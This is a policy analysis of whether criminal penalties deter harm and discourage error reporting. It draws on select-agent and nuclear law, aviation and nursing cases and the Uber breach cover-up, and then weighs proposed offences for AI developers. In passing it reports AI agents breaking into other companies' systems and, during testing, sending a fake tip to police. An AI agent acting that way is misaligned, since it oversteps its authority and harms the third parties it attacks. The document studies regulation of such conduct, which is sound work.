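After the anthrax letters, Congress made unregistered possession a crime and greatly expanded the rules on registration, vetting and security. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) provides the best available evidence on how these changes affected research. It examines publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after 2002, and uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent, for comparison.

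Scientists published more papers on select agents each year, more newcomers entered the field, and more institutions worked together. But the government had also greatly increased funding, so Dias and colleagues calculated how many papers researchers published per million dollars.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
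| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as roughly a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, although the new laws did not apply to them. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would have risen by the same proportion without the laws, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

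Even these lower figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme, points out that the study did not consider the kind of research funded. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than work in a test tube. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Papers also appear years after the funding arrives. If funding doubles this year and the extra papers take three years to appear, output per dollar halves at first, although nobody has become less productive.

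The effects on collaboration were mixed. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is odd because the new rules applied mainly to people who held such bacteria. Foreign partners may have avoided anything connected with anthrax, or the decline may have had another cause. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant more broadly that the laws had inhibited international collaboration.

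In interviews, some researchers told Casman that paperwork had made their work take twice as long and that they had spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army laboratory where Ivins had worked, said that in 1998 she waited about a month for clearance to enter its most secure area, but that by 2010 new staff waited six to nine months to start training in a less secure one. Her laboratory also followed Army rules stricter than the federal ones.

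More authors also left select agent research than left *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that many of those who left select agent research may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) report that scientists and officials told them some institutions had stopped supporting select agent research and others had cut back their visiting scientist programmes. The team spoke to a limited number of people and found little, if any, quantitative data on lost expertise or abandoned projects.

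None of this research separates the burden of criminal penalties from the burden of the rules they enforce. Paperwork, walls and background checks would cost about as much if violations carried only civil penalties. The threat of prosecution may have added some fear. In a survey that Morse describes, more than 93% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate select agents, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

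Similar rules for AI could be less burdensome, because most researchers do not need their own copy of a model. They can send it questions while the weights stay on the developer's servers, whereas a scientist testing an anthrax drug usually needs the bacteria. But a six-month wait for clearance would matter more to a developer that releases a new model every few months than to a university laboratory.

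### Why a quiet record proves little

No private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon, and the United States has had no deadly anthrax attack since 2001. This record would be likely even if the threat of long prison sentences had little effect, so it is weak evidence that the threat deters people.

Suppose that without the threat of criminal penalties, a catastrophe would happen once every 50 years on average, and that the threat halves this rate. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is then about 82% with the threat and 67% without it. Someone who was 50% confident that the threat worked should be only 55% confident after 20 years without a catastrophe. To detect the effect by comparing periods before and after the law, researchers would need more than 2,000 years of records for each period.

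They would also have to rule out other explanations. Few people want to start an epidemic, and fewer have the skill. Congress introduced the new offences at about the same time as registration and vetting, so their effects are hard to separate. According to Morse, Germany passed no new biosecurity laws after 2001 and relied mainly on older rules for handling pathogens safely. It has not had a deadly anthrax attack either.

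Amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that the 25-year minimum sentence for the nuclear-weapon offence dates from 2004. Before then, the maximum was ten years unless the offender intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. No private group had built a nuclear bomb under the lighter penalty, so the absence of such bombs since 2004 cannot show that the heavier penalty was needed.

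Smaller incidents provide a little more evidence. Laboratories sent the select agent programme 727 incident reports between 2004 and 2010, of which 639 were for releases, 88 for losses and none for thefts. Officials investigated the 88 reported losses and confirmed only one, a sample apparently destroyed at a shipping company.

The lack of reported thefts is reassuring, but it could reflect vetting, fear of prison or thefts that nobody noticed. A scientist who takes a few bacteria and grows more at home leaves a full vial behind, so the theft may go unnoticed. The 639 releases suggest that accidents were much more common than crimes, and the offences in the table do little to prevent accidents.

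### The work done by other controls

The case that led to the first select agent law shows why it matters who can obtain a pathogen. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier. No law prevented him from having them. He used a false letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory, and the supplier sent three vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police recovered the vials unopened from his car, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

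A possession offence would have made Harris easier to prosecute and might have deterred him. But a proper check by the supplier would have stopped him from obtaining the plague bacteria even if he had not feared prison. Congress required such checks in 1996.

Licensing also gives regulators a sanction they can use quickly. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory, and the university broke the rules by not reporting it. After the infection came to light in 2007, the CDC suspended the university's select agent research within months, whereas prosecutors needed most of a year to convict Butler. The university later paid a $1 million civil penalty.

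Vetting is less reliable against an insider who seems trustworthy. Researchers in the survey considered background checks the most effective part of the rules, but Ivins had worked at the Army laboratory for decades. After the FBI identified him, regulators required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess employees' suitability continually and train staff to report suspicious behaviour. These measures may catch a troubled employee before he acts, even if the threat of prison doesn't deter him because he expects to avoid being caught or doesn't care.

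Nuclear weapons are also hard to build because the materials are scarce. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large, expensive plants can make. Inspectors can weigh the stock and notice when some is missing.

Designs are easier to steal. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch contractor, copied plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After he returned to Pakistan, he helped the country enrich uranium and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. The prison sentence did not stop the designs from spreading, though the difficulty of producing enriched uranium slowed their use. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed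 years to build its plants, and Libya gave up before it had a bomb.

### Controls for model weights

Model weights are more like Khan's plans than like plutonium, except that they are already the finished product. A thief needs computers to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Controls on advanced chips can therefore slow a rival that wants to train its own model, but they offer much less protection against someone who already has a copy of the weights.

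Inventories would not work well either, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Pathogen inventories share this weakness to some extent, since a small sample can be grown into a large one. To protect model weights, a developer would instead have to record every attempt to copy the file, limit how much data can leave its servers, and require two people to approve any transfer.

Licensing and vetting have closer counterparts in AI. A government could require developers of hazardous models to register, and it could inspect their security and check the background of anyone able to copy the weights. This should be easier than regulating pathogens, because model weights have no natural source, whereas anthrax occurs in soil. But these controls would have little effect on weights that anyone can download.

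A criminal penalty would support these controls in two ways. It would give a registered developer's staff a reason not to falsify access records or lie to inspectors. And an offence of knowingly possessing stolen weights would let police arrest someone holding a copy before he used it, without having to prove that he had stolen it or planned an attack. The offence would also cover an employee who took weights because of his beliefs, whom current trade-secret law may not reach.

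Such an offence would need a workable definition of a copy of a model. The smallpox offence covers derivatives of the virus that contain more than 85% of its gene sequence, and scientists worried that this might include related viruses used in ordinary research. The Justice Department advised in 2008 that the offence did not cover other naturally occurring viruses. A thief could retrain a stolen model until many of its weights had changed, or use it to train a smaller model that contained none of the original weights. Pathogen law has a related gap. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article from April 2026, notes that the select agent rules cover whole genomes but leave out shorter dangerous sequences.

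## Aviation, medicine and data breaches: punishment and the reporting of errors

Thomas Butler was prosecuted after he reported that vials of plague bacteria were missing. Opponents of criminal penalties worry that, after cases like his, an engineer who expects prosecution may stop reporting mistakes, stop writing them down and eventually stop looking for them. Faults would then go uncorrected, so a law meant to prevent accidents could make them more likely.

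Much of the evidence comes from aviation, where regulators depend on pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses that nobody else may have noticed.

### Near misses in the Netherlands and Denmark

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abort its takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, according to Moxon in the magazine *Flight International*. The figure rests on one incident in one country, and it came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic and was campaigning to protect controllers from prosecution.

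Incident reporting fell similarly in Denmark after publicity rather than a prosecution. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law required the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). Fear of embarrassment may therefore deter reporting as much as fear of prosecution, in which case removing criminal penalties would not be enough to make people report errors.

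In 2001, the Danish parliament changed the law to require pilots, controllers and certified mechanics to report safety problems. Those who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined, unless the case involved an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Anyone who broke the promise of confidentiality could be punished.

GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, reports in *Roadmap to a Just Culture* that Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year of non-punitive reporting, compared with 15 the year before. But Hudson notes in *Drawing the Line* that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, when two aircraft come too close together. Those reports roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Pilots had already been reporting problems during flights, and their reports rose by more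 than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

These increases are measured, but nobody knows how much of them came from removing the threat of prosecution. The same Danish law also promised confidentiality and shifted punishment from making a mistake to failing to report it.

It is harder to show that more reports make flying safer. The Danish reports showed that private pilots kept straying onto runways, mainly at one airport with a complicated layout. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign encouraged reporting, and then fell to nine by 2006. Danish aviation as a whole averaged about 3,700 reports a year, so a general decline in reporting probably does not explain the fall.

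According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol once said that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting. Eurocontrol based this partly on compliance with its own safety rules, not just on accidents. Even so, the claim that less reporting leads to more accidents, though plausible, has much weaker support than the claim that fear reduces reporting.

### Where aviation draws the line

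The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) forbids governments and companies from using incident reports to attribute blame or liability. Companies must check the reports they receive for hazards, correct any they find and tell staff what they have done. A company that finds a safety risk must send the regulator its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the report. The public sees only anonymised summaries.

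Employers may not punish staff for what a report reveals, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, which is close to gross negligence. Protection against prosecution is less secure. Under *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, in the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, the government may extend some of the protection to civil or criminal proceedings, but does not have to.

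Hudson, a psychologist who was advising on Dutch law, claims there is no evidence that the threat of prosecution makes aviation staff more careful. Most errors are slips that nobody chooses to make, such as turning the wrong switch while watching an engine gauge. He thinks deterrence might work only for conduct that people can recognise as unacceptable at the time, whether or not it causes harm. His examples include drinking on duty and signing off equipment without checking it.

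That distinction would also suit AI developers. It would separate an engineer's slip, such as mistyping a network setting, from a decision to switch off monitoring in breach of a written rule. Hudson's doubts about deterrence apply less well to executives. A pilot has a strong reason to avoid a crash because he is on the plane, whereas an executive who shortens a safety test may gain from an earlier launch and face no physical danger.

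### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, meant to give a patient a sedative before a scan. She instead took a paralysing drug from an electronic medicine cabinet, missing several warnings, and the patient died. Vaught promptly admitted the mistake. The hospital did not report it to state regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip almost a year later.

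In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She lost her nursing licence and received three years of supervised probation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1st state passes law to decriminalize medical errors*. Nurses could see that Vaught had been convicted after owning up to her error, while prosecutors never charged the hospital, which had kept quiet. Danish aviation law is intended to have the opposite effect.

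Ladd reports in *Criminal immunity for KY medical providers who make mistakes wins unanimous legislative* that the conviction led to protests and resignations among health workers. Many nurses and patient-safety organisations predicted that staff would hide errors, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did. A fall in error reports would have been hard to interpret, because the pandemic had left hospitals short of staff and nurses who feared losing their licences had a reason to hide mistakes even without the threat of prosecution.

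Kentucky's legislature responded in 2024 by unanimously passing a law on medical errors. *As the First State to Decriminalize Medical Errors, Kentucky Reinforces the Importance* (Schell, 2024) describes it as giving health care providers criminal immunity for inadvertent errors. But *An Act relating to immunity from criminal liability for health care providers* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2024) excludes gross negligence and wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Criminal negligence already requires a gross departure from normal care, so the law may protect few people whom prosecutors could have convicted before. A Kentucky prosecutor could still argue that a nurse who missed as many warnings as Vaught was grossly negligent.

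Kentucky's law also gives a nurse immunity whether she reports a mistake or hides it, whereas a Danish air traffic controller had to report within 72 hours to get immunity. The Kentucky law therefore reduces the incentive to hide a mistake without adding one to report it.

### Punishing the cover-up at Uber

Supporters of criminal penalties can reply that the law should punish people for hiding errors, not for making them. The best-known American example of such punishment is the case of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer.

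In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had stolen a large amount of its data, which turned out to include records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to it under oath ten days before. He did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later. By then the same hackers had tried to extort money from another company.

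In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and concealing it. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge instead gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, but warned that future offenders should expect to go to prison.

Sullivan appealed. His lawyers argued that if prosecutors based the obstruction charge on withholding information, they had to prove he had a duty to disclose it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). He also claimed that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* reports that the judges at the hearing questioned whether a bounty programme could cover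 this kind of payment.

The appeals court upheld both of Sullivan's convictions in March 2025. Judge McKeown (2025) issued an amended opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* that November, again upholding them, and the court refused to rehear the case. In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review it. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* quotes McKeown as writing that the verdict showed the importance of "transparency even in failure situations".

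There is no good evidence that security officers now disclose more breaches because of the verdict. Many have said they worry about personal liability, but worry could lead them either to report sooner or to put less in writing. Counting disclosures would not isolate the verdict's effect. In December 2023 new federal rules began requiring public companies to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it was material, so disclosures might have risen even if the jury had acquitted Sullivan. Uber had also paid $148 million in 2018 to settle the states' civil claims over the same cover-up, which gave companies another reason to disclose breaches.

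The offences Sullivan was convicted of would often not apply to an AI developer. Misprision requires an underlying felony. The hackers had committed one, but an AI agent cannot. If nobody intended the intrusion, the developer has probably not committed one either. The obstruction offence requires a pending proceeding, such as the FTC's, and a developer that finds an unknown intrusion in its records may not be under investigation. Federal law also punishes people who destroy or falsify records to impede a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, but someone who leaves the logs intact and tells nobody may have committed no crime.

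### Would developers still search their own logs?

Anthropic found the 2026 intrusions by searching the transcripts of its old tests. A criminal penalty for the intrusions themselves might have discouraged it from searching.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its old logs contain evidence of an unnoticed intrusion. If there was one, outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it, and the penalty is $50 million whether they discover it or the developer discloses it. The developer's expected penalty is $1 million if it does not search the logs and $10 million if it searches and discloses whatever it finds. Searching therefore adds $9 million to its expected penalty, and doubling the penalty would raise that to $18 million. The difference could matter even more to individuals facing prison.

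The heavier penalty would still give the developer more reason to prevent intrusions in its next test, but it also discourages the developer from finding out about an intrusion in the last one. Governments can reduce this conflict by making outsiders more likely to discover intrusions. If outsiders had a 60% chance of finding the intrusion, the expected penalty for not looking would rise to $6 million, and searching would cost only $4 million more.

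Anthropic may have felt free to publish what it found because the main federal hacking law requires intent. A law that made careless intrusions a crime would remove that reassurance, and company lawyers might then insist on approving any search of old records.

### The incentive not to test

Critics of fault-based liability argue that it also discourages testing before an accident, because a bad result becomes evidence against a developer that releases the model anyway.

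The strength of this incentive depends on the state of mind the law requires. Ignorance is often a defence to recklessness, but under a negligence standard, failing to run an obvious test can itself be the fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did not have one either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap test that its competitors also skipped. Prosecutors who had to prove recklessness could not rely on that argument alone.

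Under strict liability, a developer gains no advantage from ignorance before an accident, because it is liable whatever it knew. But a developer that would be strictly liable for an undiscovered intrusion still has a reason not to look for it in old logs.

Kierans and colleagues think careful documentation can reduce the liability of responsible developers by helping them prove that they took proper care. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers took this view of nuclear operators. But they also describe how Japan's nuclear industry practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, while appearing to follow formal procedures. The two findings are compatible because good records help a company that is confident of its own safety. Regulators most need to hear from companies that suspect a serious problem, and those companies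 may prefer not to have it on paper.

### Public reports and late reports

In September 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that companies and the federal government should share more with the public about what AI models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Several senators supported him, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Painter argued that more openness about the Hugging Face break-in could help others learn from it.

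Publicity halved error reporting in Denmark in the 1990s, and the country responded by publishing anonymous summaries. This works for thousands of pilots, but there are so few AI developers that readers could easily guess whose agents had broken into three companies. A government might instead name the developer and publish the facts of the incident, but keep the names of the staff who reported it confidential. This would still be embarrassing for the company, so the government could not rely on it to volunteer reports.

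On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

A statement of this kind cannot create an offence, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill will probably take it seriously. Whether it speeds up reporting may depend on when the delay is measured from. If it is measured from the incident, a developer that finds a six-month-old intrusion is already late and may decide not to report it. The developer can still report on time if the delay is measured from discovery, though it can also avoid the deadline by not looking for intrusions.

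### Combining protection with punishment

A law can protect people who report, penalise those who miss a reporting deadline, or make it a crime to knowingly hide an incident. The table shows what would happen to three developers who carelessly let their agents break into another company.

| Law | Never searched its logs | Found the intrusion and reported it | Found the intrusion and hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
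| Penalty for the intrusion only | Penalty if outsiders discover it | Certain penalty | Penalty if outsiders discover it |
| The same penalty, with protection for those who report | Penalty if outsiders discover it | No penalty | Penalty if outsiders discover it |
| Duty to report known incidents, with a civil penalty for silence | No penalty | No penalty | Civil penalty if outsiders discover it |
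| Offence of knowing concealment only | No penalty | No penalty | Prosecution if outsiders discover it |
| Duty to search logs, protection for those who report, and an offence of concealment | Civil penalty if inspectors notice | No penalty | Prosecution if outsiders discover it |

A duty to report incidents and an offence of concealing them both apply only to a developer that knows an incident has happened. If either is used alone, knowing about an incident is risky, and the developer's safest course may be not to look for one. A duty to search the logs deals with this problem, and inspectors can enforce it with civil penalties because they only need to check whether the search took place.

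The criminal part of the combined law could then be narrow. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone knew about an incident and deliberately hid it or lied about it, and internal messages may show this. They would not have to persuade a jury that a test environment was inadequate. People can also recognise this conduct as wrong at the time, and Hudson thinks deterrence might work in such cases. A careful engineer who reports his own mistake would have little to fear from such an offence.

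A developer that reports promptly could be protected from prosecution and fines but still have to compensate victims for the damage. This protection would have to cover everyone who reports an honest mistake, unlike leniency for cartels, which rewards only the first to confess, because the government wants to hear about every mistake.

Such a promise could also permit carelessness if it had no limit. A developer might lose control of its agents every week, report each incident on time and change nothing. Alaska Airlines faced a similar problem with its staff and, according to GAIN Working Group E, reserved the right to discipline an employee whose repeated errors showed a general lack of care. An AI law could likewise protect a developer when it first reports a fault, but not when the same fault causes a second incident after the developer has had time to repair it.

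## Offences and penalties proposed for AI developers

Most laws written specifically for AI developers carry only civil penalties. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress and legal researchers proposed criminal offences for developers that fail to control their systems. The proposals differ mainly in what prosecutors would have to prove, which affects how likely a conviction would be.

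### Civil penalties in force or before Congress

The table's figures for the two federal bills come from the 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and from Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

| Law or bill | Status | What it punishes | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Failing to publish a safety framework, follow it or report a critical incident; false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
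| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Failing to publish safety information or report incidents; false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Fines on developers of general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | Intentional or negligent breach of duties such as assessing and reducing systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
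| FRONTIER Act: ordinary duties | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Breaking rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Disobeying an order to suspend or restrict a model | $10 million per violation per day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Breaking rules on reporting incidents and being able to shut models down | $20 million per day |

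California's and New York's laws mostly punish developers for secrecy or for breaking their own promises. California sets no minimum standard for a developer's safety framework, so a developer can avoid a penalty by making only weak promises and keeping them. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

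The maximum penalties in the federal bills are much larger because they grow daily. A violation of the FRONTIER Act that lasted a year could cost a company $365 million. The smallest companies in the bill's top tier have revenue of just over $5 billion over three years, so that penalty would be about 22% of their average annual revenue. But regulators in other fields seldom impose the maximum.

The FRONTIER Act's inspections may matter more. Developers in the top tier, which also requires spending of at least $10 billion on AI over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safeguards at least every six months. The assessors could see unredacted records, would examine internal use as well as public releases, and could refer violations to the Attorney General. Their assessments would make it more likely that someone notices an intrusion the developer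 has missed or hidden. Each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, which is a weakness, though the government could revoke the assessor's licence.

Developers would have to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements for disclosure, audits and incident reports, so it would probably displace much of the California and New York laws. State attorneys general could still sue to collect the federal penalties.

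### A crime of disobeying an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act also contains a narrow criminal offence of wilfully breaking an order to suspend or restrict work on a model, or wilfully directing someone else to break one. Offenders could receive ten years in prison, a fine of $1 million per violation, or both. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a foreseeable risk that it would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals.

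This offence would be much easier to prove than recklessness. If an executive received an order that named a model and described what had to stop, and he told his staff to carry on, prosecutors would need little more than the order and his message. The bill also prevents a defendant from contesting a final order's validity during enforcement. The developer would instead have to challenge it separately in a federal court in Washington. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted a similar limit for people prosecuted under wartime price controls, who had been given another way to contest the rules.

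The threat would probably deter well, but only once officials had noticed the danger. It would not have helped in July, because the break-in was over before OpenAI or the government knew whose agents were responsible.

### Three broader offences

Other proposals would punish developers that had received no order. The table compares two bills with an offence designed by Slabe.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Slabe's offence |
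|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Failing to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking by an agent | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | Developing and deploying an AI system that causes serious harm |
| State of mind | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | None in the sponsors' summary | None for prosecutors to prove |
| Defendant | Developers, with a separate rule for those who run agents | Any person or company | Companies |
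| Penalty | Prison, according to a sponsor | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Conviction of the company, with orders to withdraw a model or reform |
| Defence | Reasonable safeguards | None in the sponsors' summary | The company proves that it took reasonable precautions |

### Careless control of AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to developers that did not intend their agents to enter anyone's computer. According to MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

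Prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, what the agent could do, but not that anyone expected a break-in. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could rarely deny knowing about them. A developer that avoided such tests could still be guilty under the "reason to know" standard, which removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant. The main question in most trials would therefore be whether the safeguards were reasonable.

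Hawley has described the offence more narrowly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes an article in which he wrote that corporations would be liable if they designed agents "in a reckless fashion". It also reports that prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crime. Knowledge, recklessness and having reason to know are different standards. For example, a start-up might adapt another company's model to book travel without reading the published report on the model's hacking skills. It would have reason to know about those skills, but it would not actually know about them or consciously take a risk. It could be guilty under the "reason to know" version MeriTalk describes, but probably not under either of Hawley's.

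A separate rule would make operators, the people or companies that run an agent, liable for knowingly running one that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. If the final law applied recklessness to the agent in this way, courts would have to decide whether software can be reckless. Congress could avoid the problem by applying the recklessness test to the operator's decision to run the agent.

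Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. Under the existing Act, the maximum sentence for recklessly causing damage is usually five years for a first offence. But a duty to implement safeguards would most naturally apply to the company. To imprison an executive, prosecutors would have to prove personal fault, unless Congress also adopted a rule like the one for food and drug executives.

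Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing that companies facing liability would give "a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models. Nobody has tested this prediction, but the offence concerns decisions that developers make, such as how well to seal a test environment, whereas current hacking law applies only if someone intends an intrusion.

Developers could also remain criminally liable when their contracts shift civil liability to customers, because a contract cannot transfer criminal guilt. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, which may leave those customers to pay any damages.

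It is a little unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. They announced it, according to Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

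Congress has shown some willingness to criminalise other conduct by AI companies. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act. The act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Lawmakers may find it harder to agree on an offence for poor security, because its victims are less obvious. Other proposals are civil. On 7 October a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

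### A ban on superintelligence

A planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders's office called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors had not formally introduced it by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

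*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

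Both definitions would cause trouble in court. A model that beats the average adult at law exams, programming and translation might already meet the first, but it might not if the comparison is with the best human experts. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets the second, so prosecutors would have to rely on smaller tests and on experts who disagree about what the results mean.

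The summary lists no state-of-mind requirement, but courts would probably impose one because the prison sentence is so long. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the law against owning an unregistered machine gun had no explicit knowledge requirement, but the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the owner knew his rifle could fire automatically. By the same reasoning, prosecutors would have to prove that a developer knew about the capabilities that made its model superintelligent. A developer unsure whether its model had those capabilities might therefore avoid finding out.

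The pause could be easier to enforce than the ban if Congress defined advanced development by something measurable, such as computing power. Training a very large model takes a huge data centre and many employees and suppliers, so a company could not easily hide it. If the chance of conviction were 50%, even a two-year sentence would mean an expected year in prison, which should deter most executives. A 20-year maximum would add deterrence mainly for executives who expected superintelligence to bring them enormous wealth or power.

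Sanders and Casar say their proposed 20-year maximum sentence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main nuclear-weapon offence carries a minimum sentence of 25 years, but it is clearer because people who build a bomb know what they are making.

The "corporate death penalty" presumably means dissolving the company, which prosecutors might hesitate to ask for. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation of Enron, and the firm collapsed. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, few of whom had anything to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. If an AI developer were dissolved, its creditors might also want to sell its model weights. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a company that had only broken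 the pause might own dangerous models that didn't meet the definition of superintelligence.

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe's offence would punish the company for what it failed to prevent, which would avoid the problem of finding a guilty individual. It is based on section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025. If a salesman at a large insurer lies to customers to win it business, the insurer commits an offence unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors do not have to show that any manager knew about the lies.

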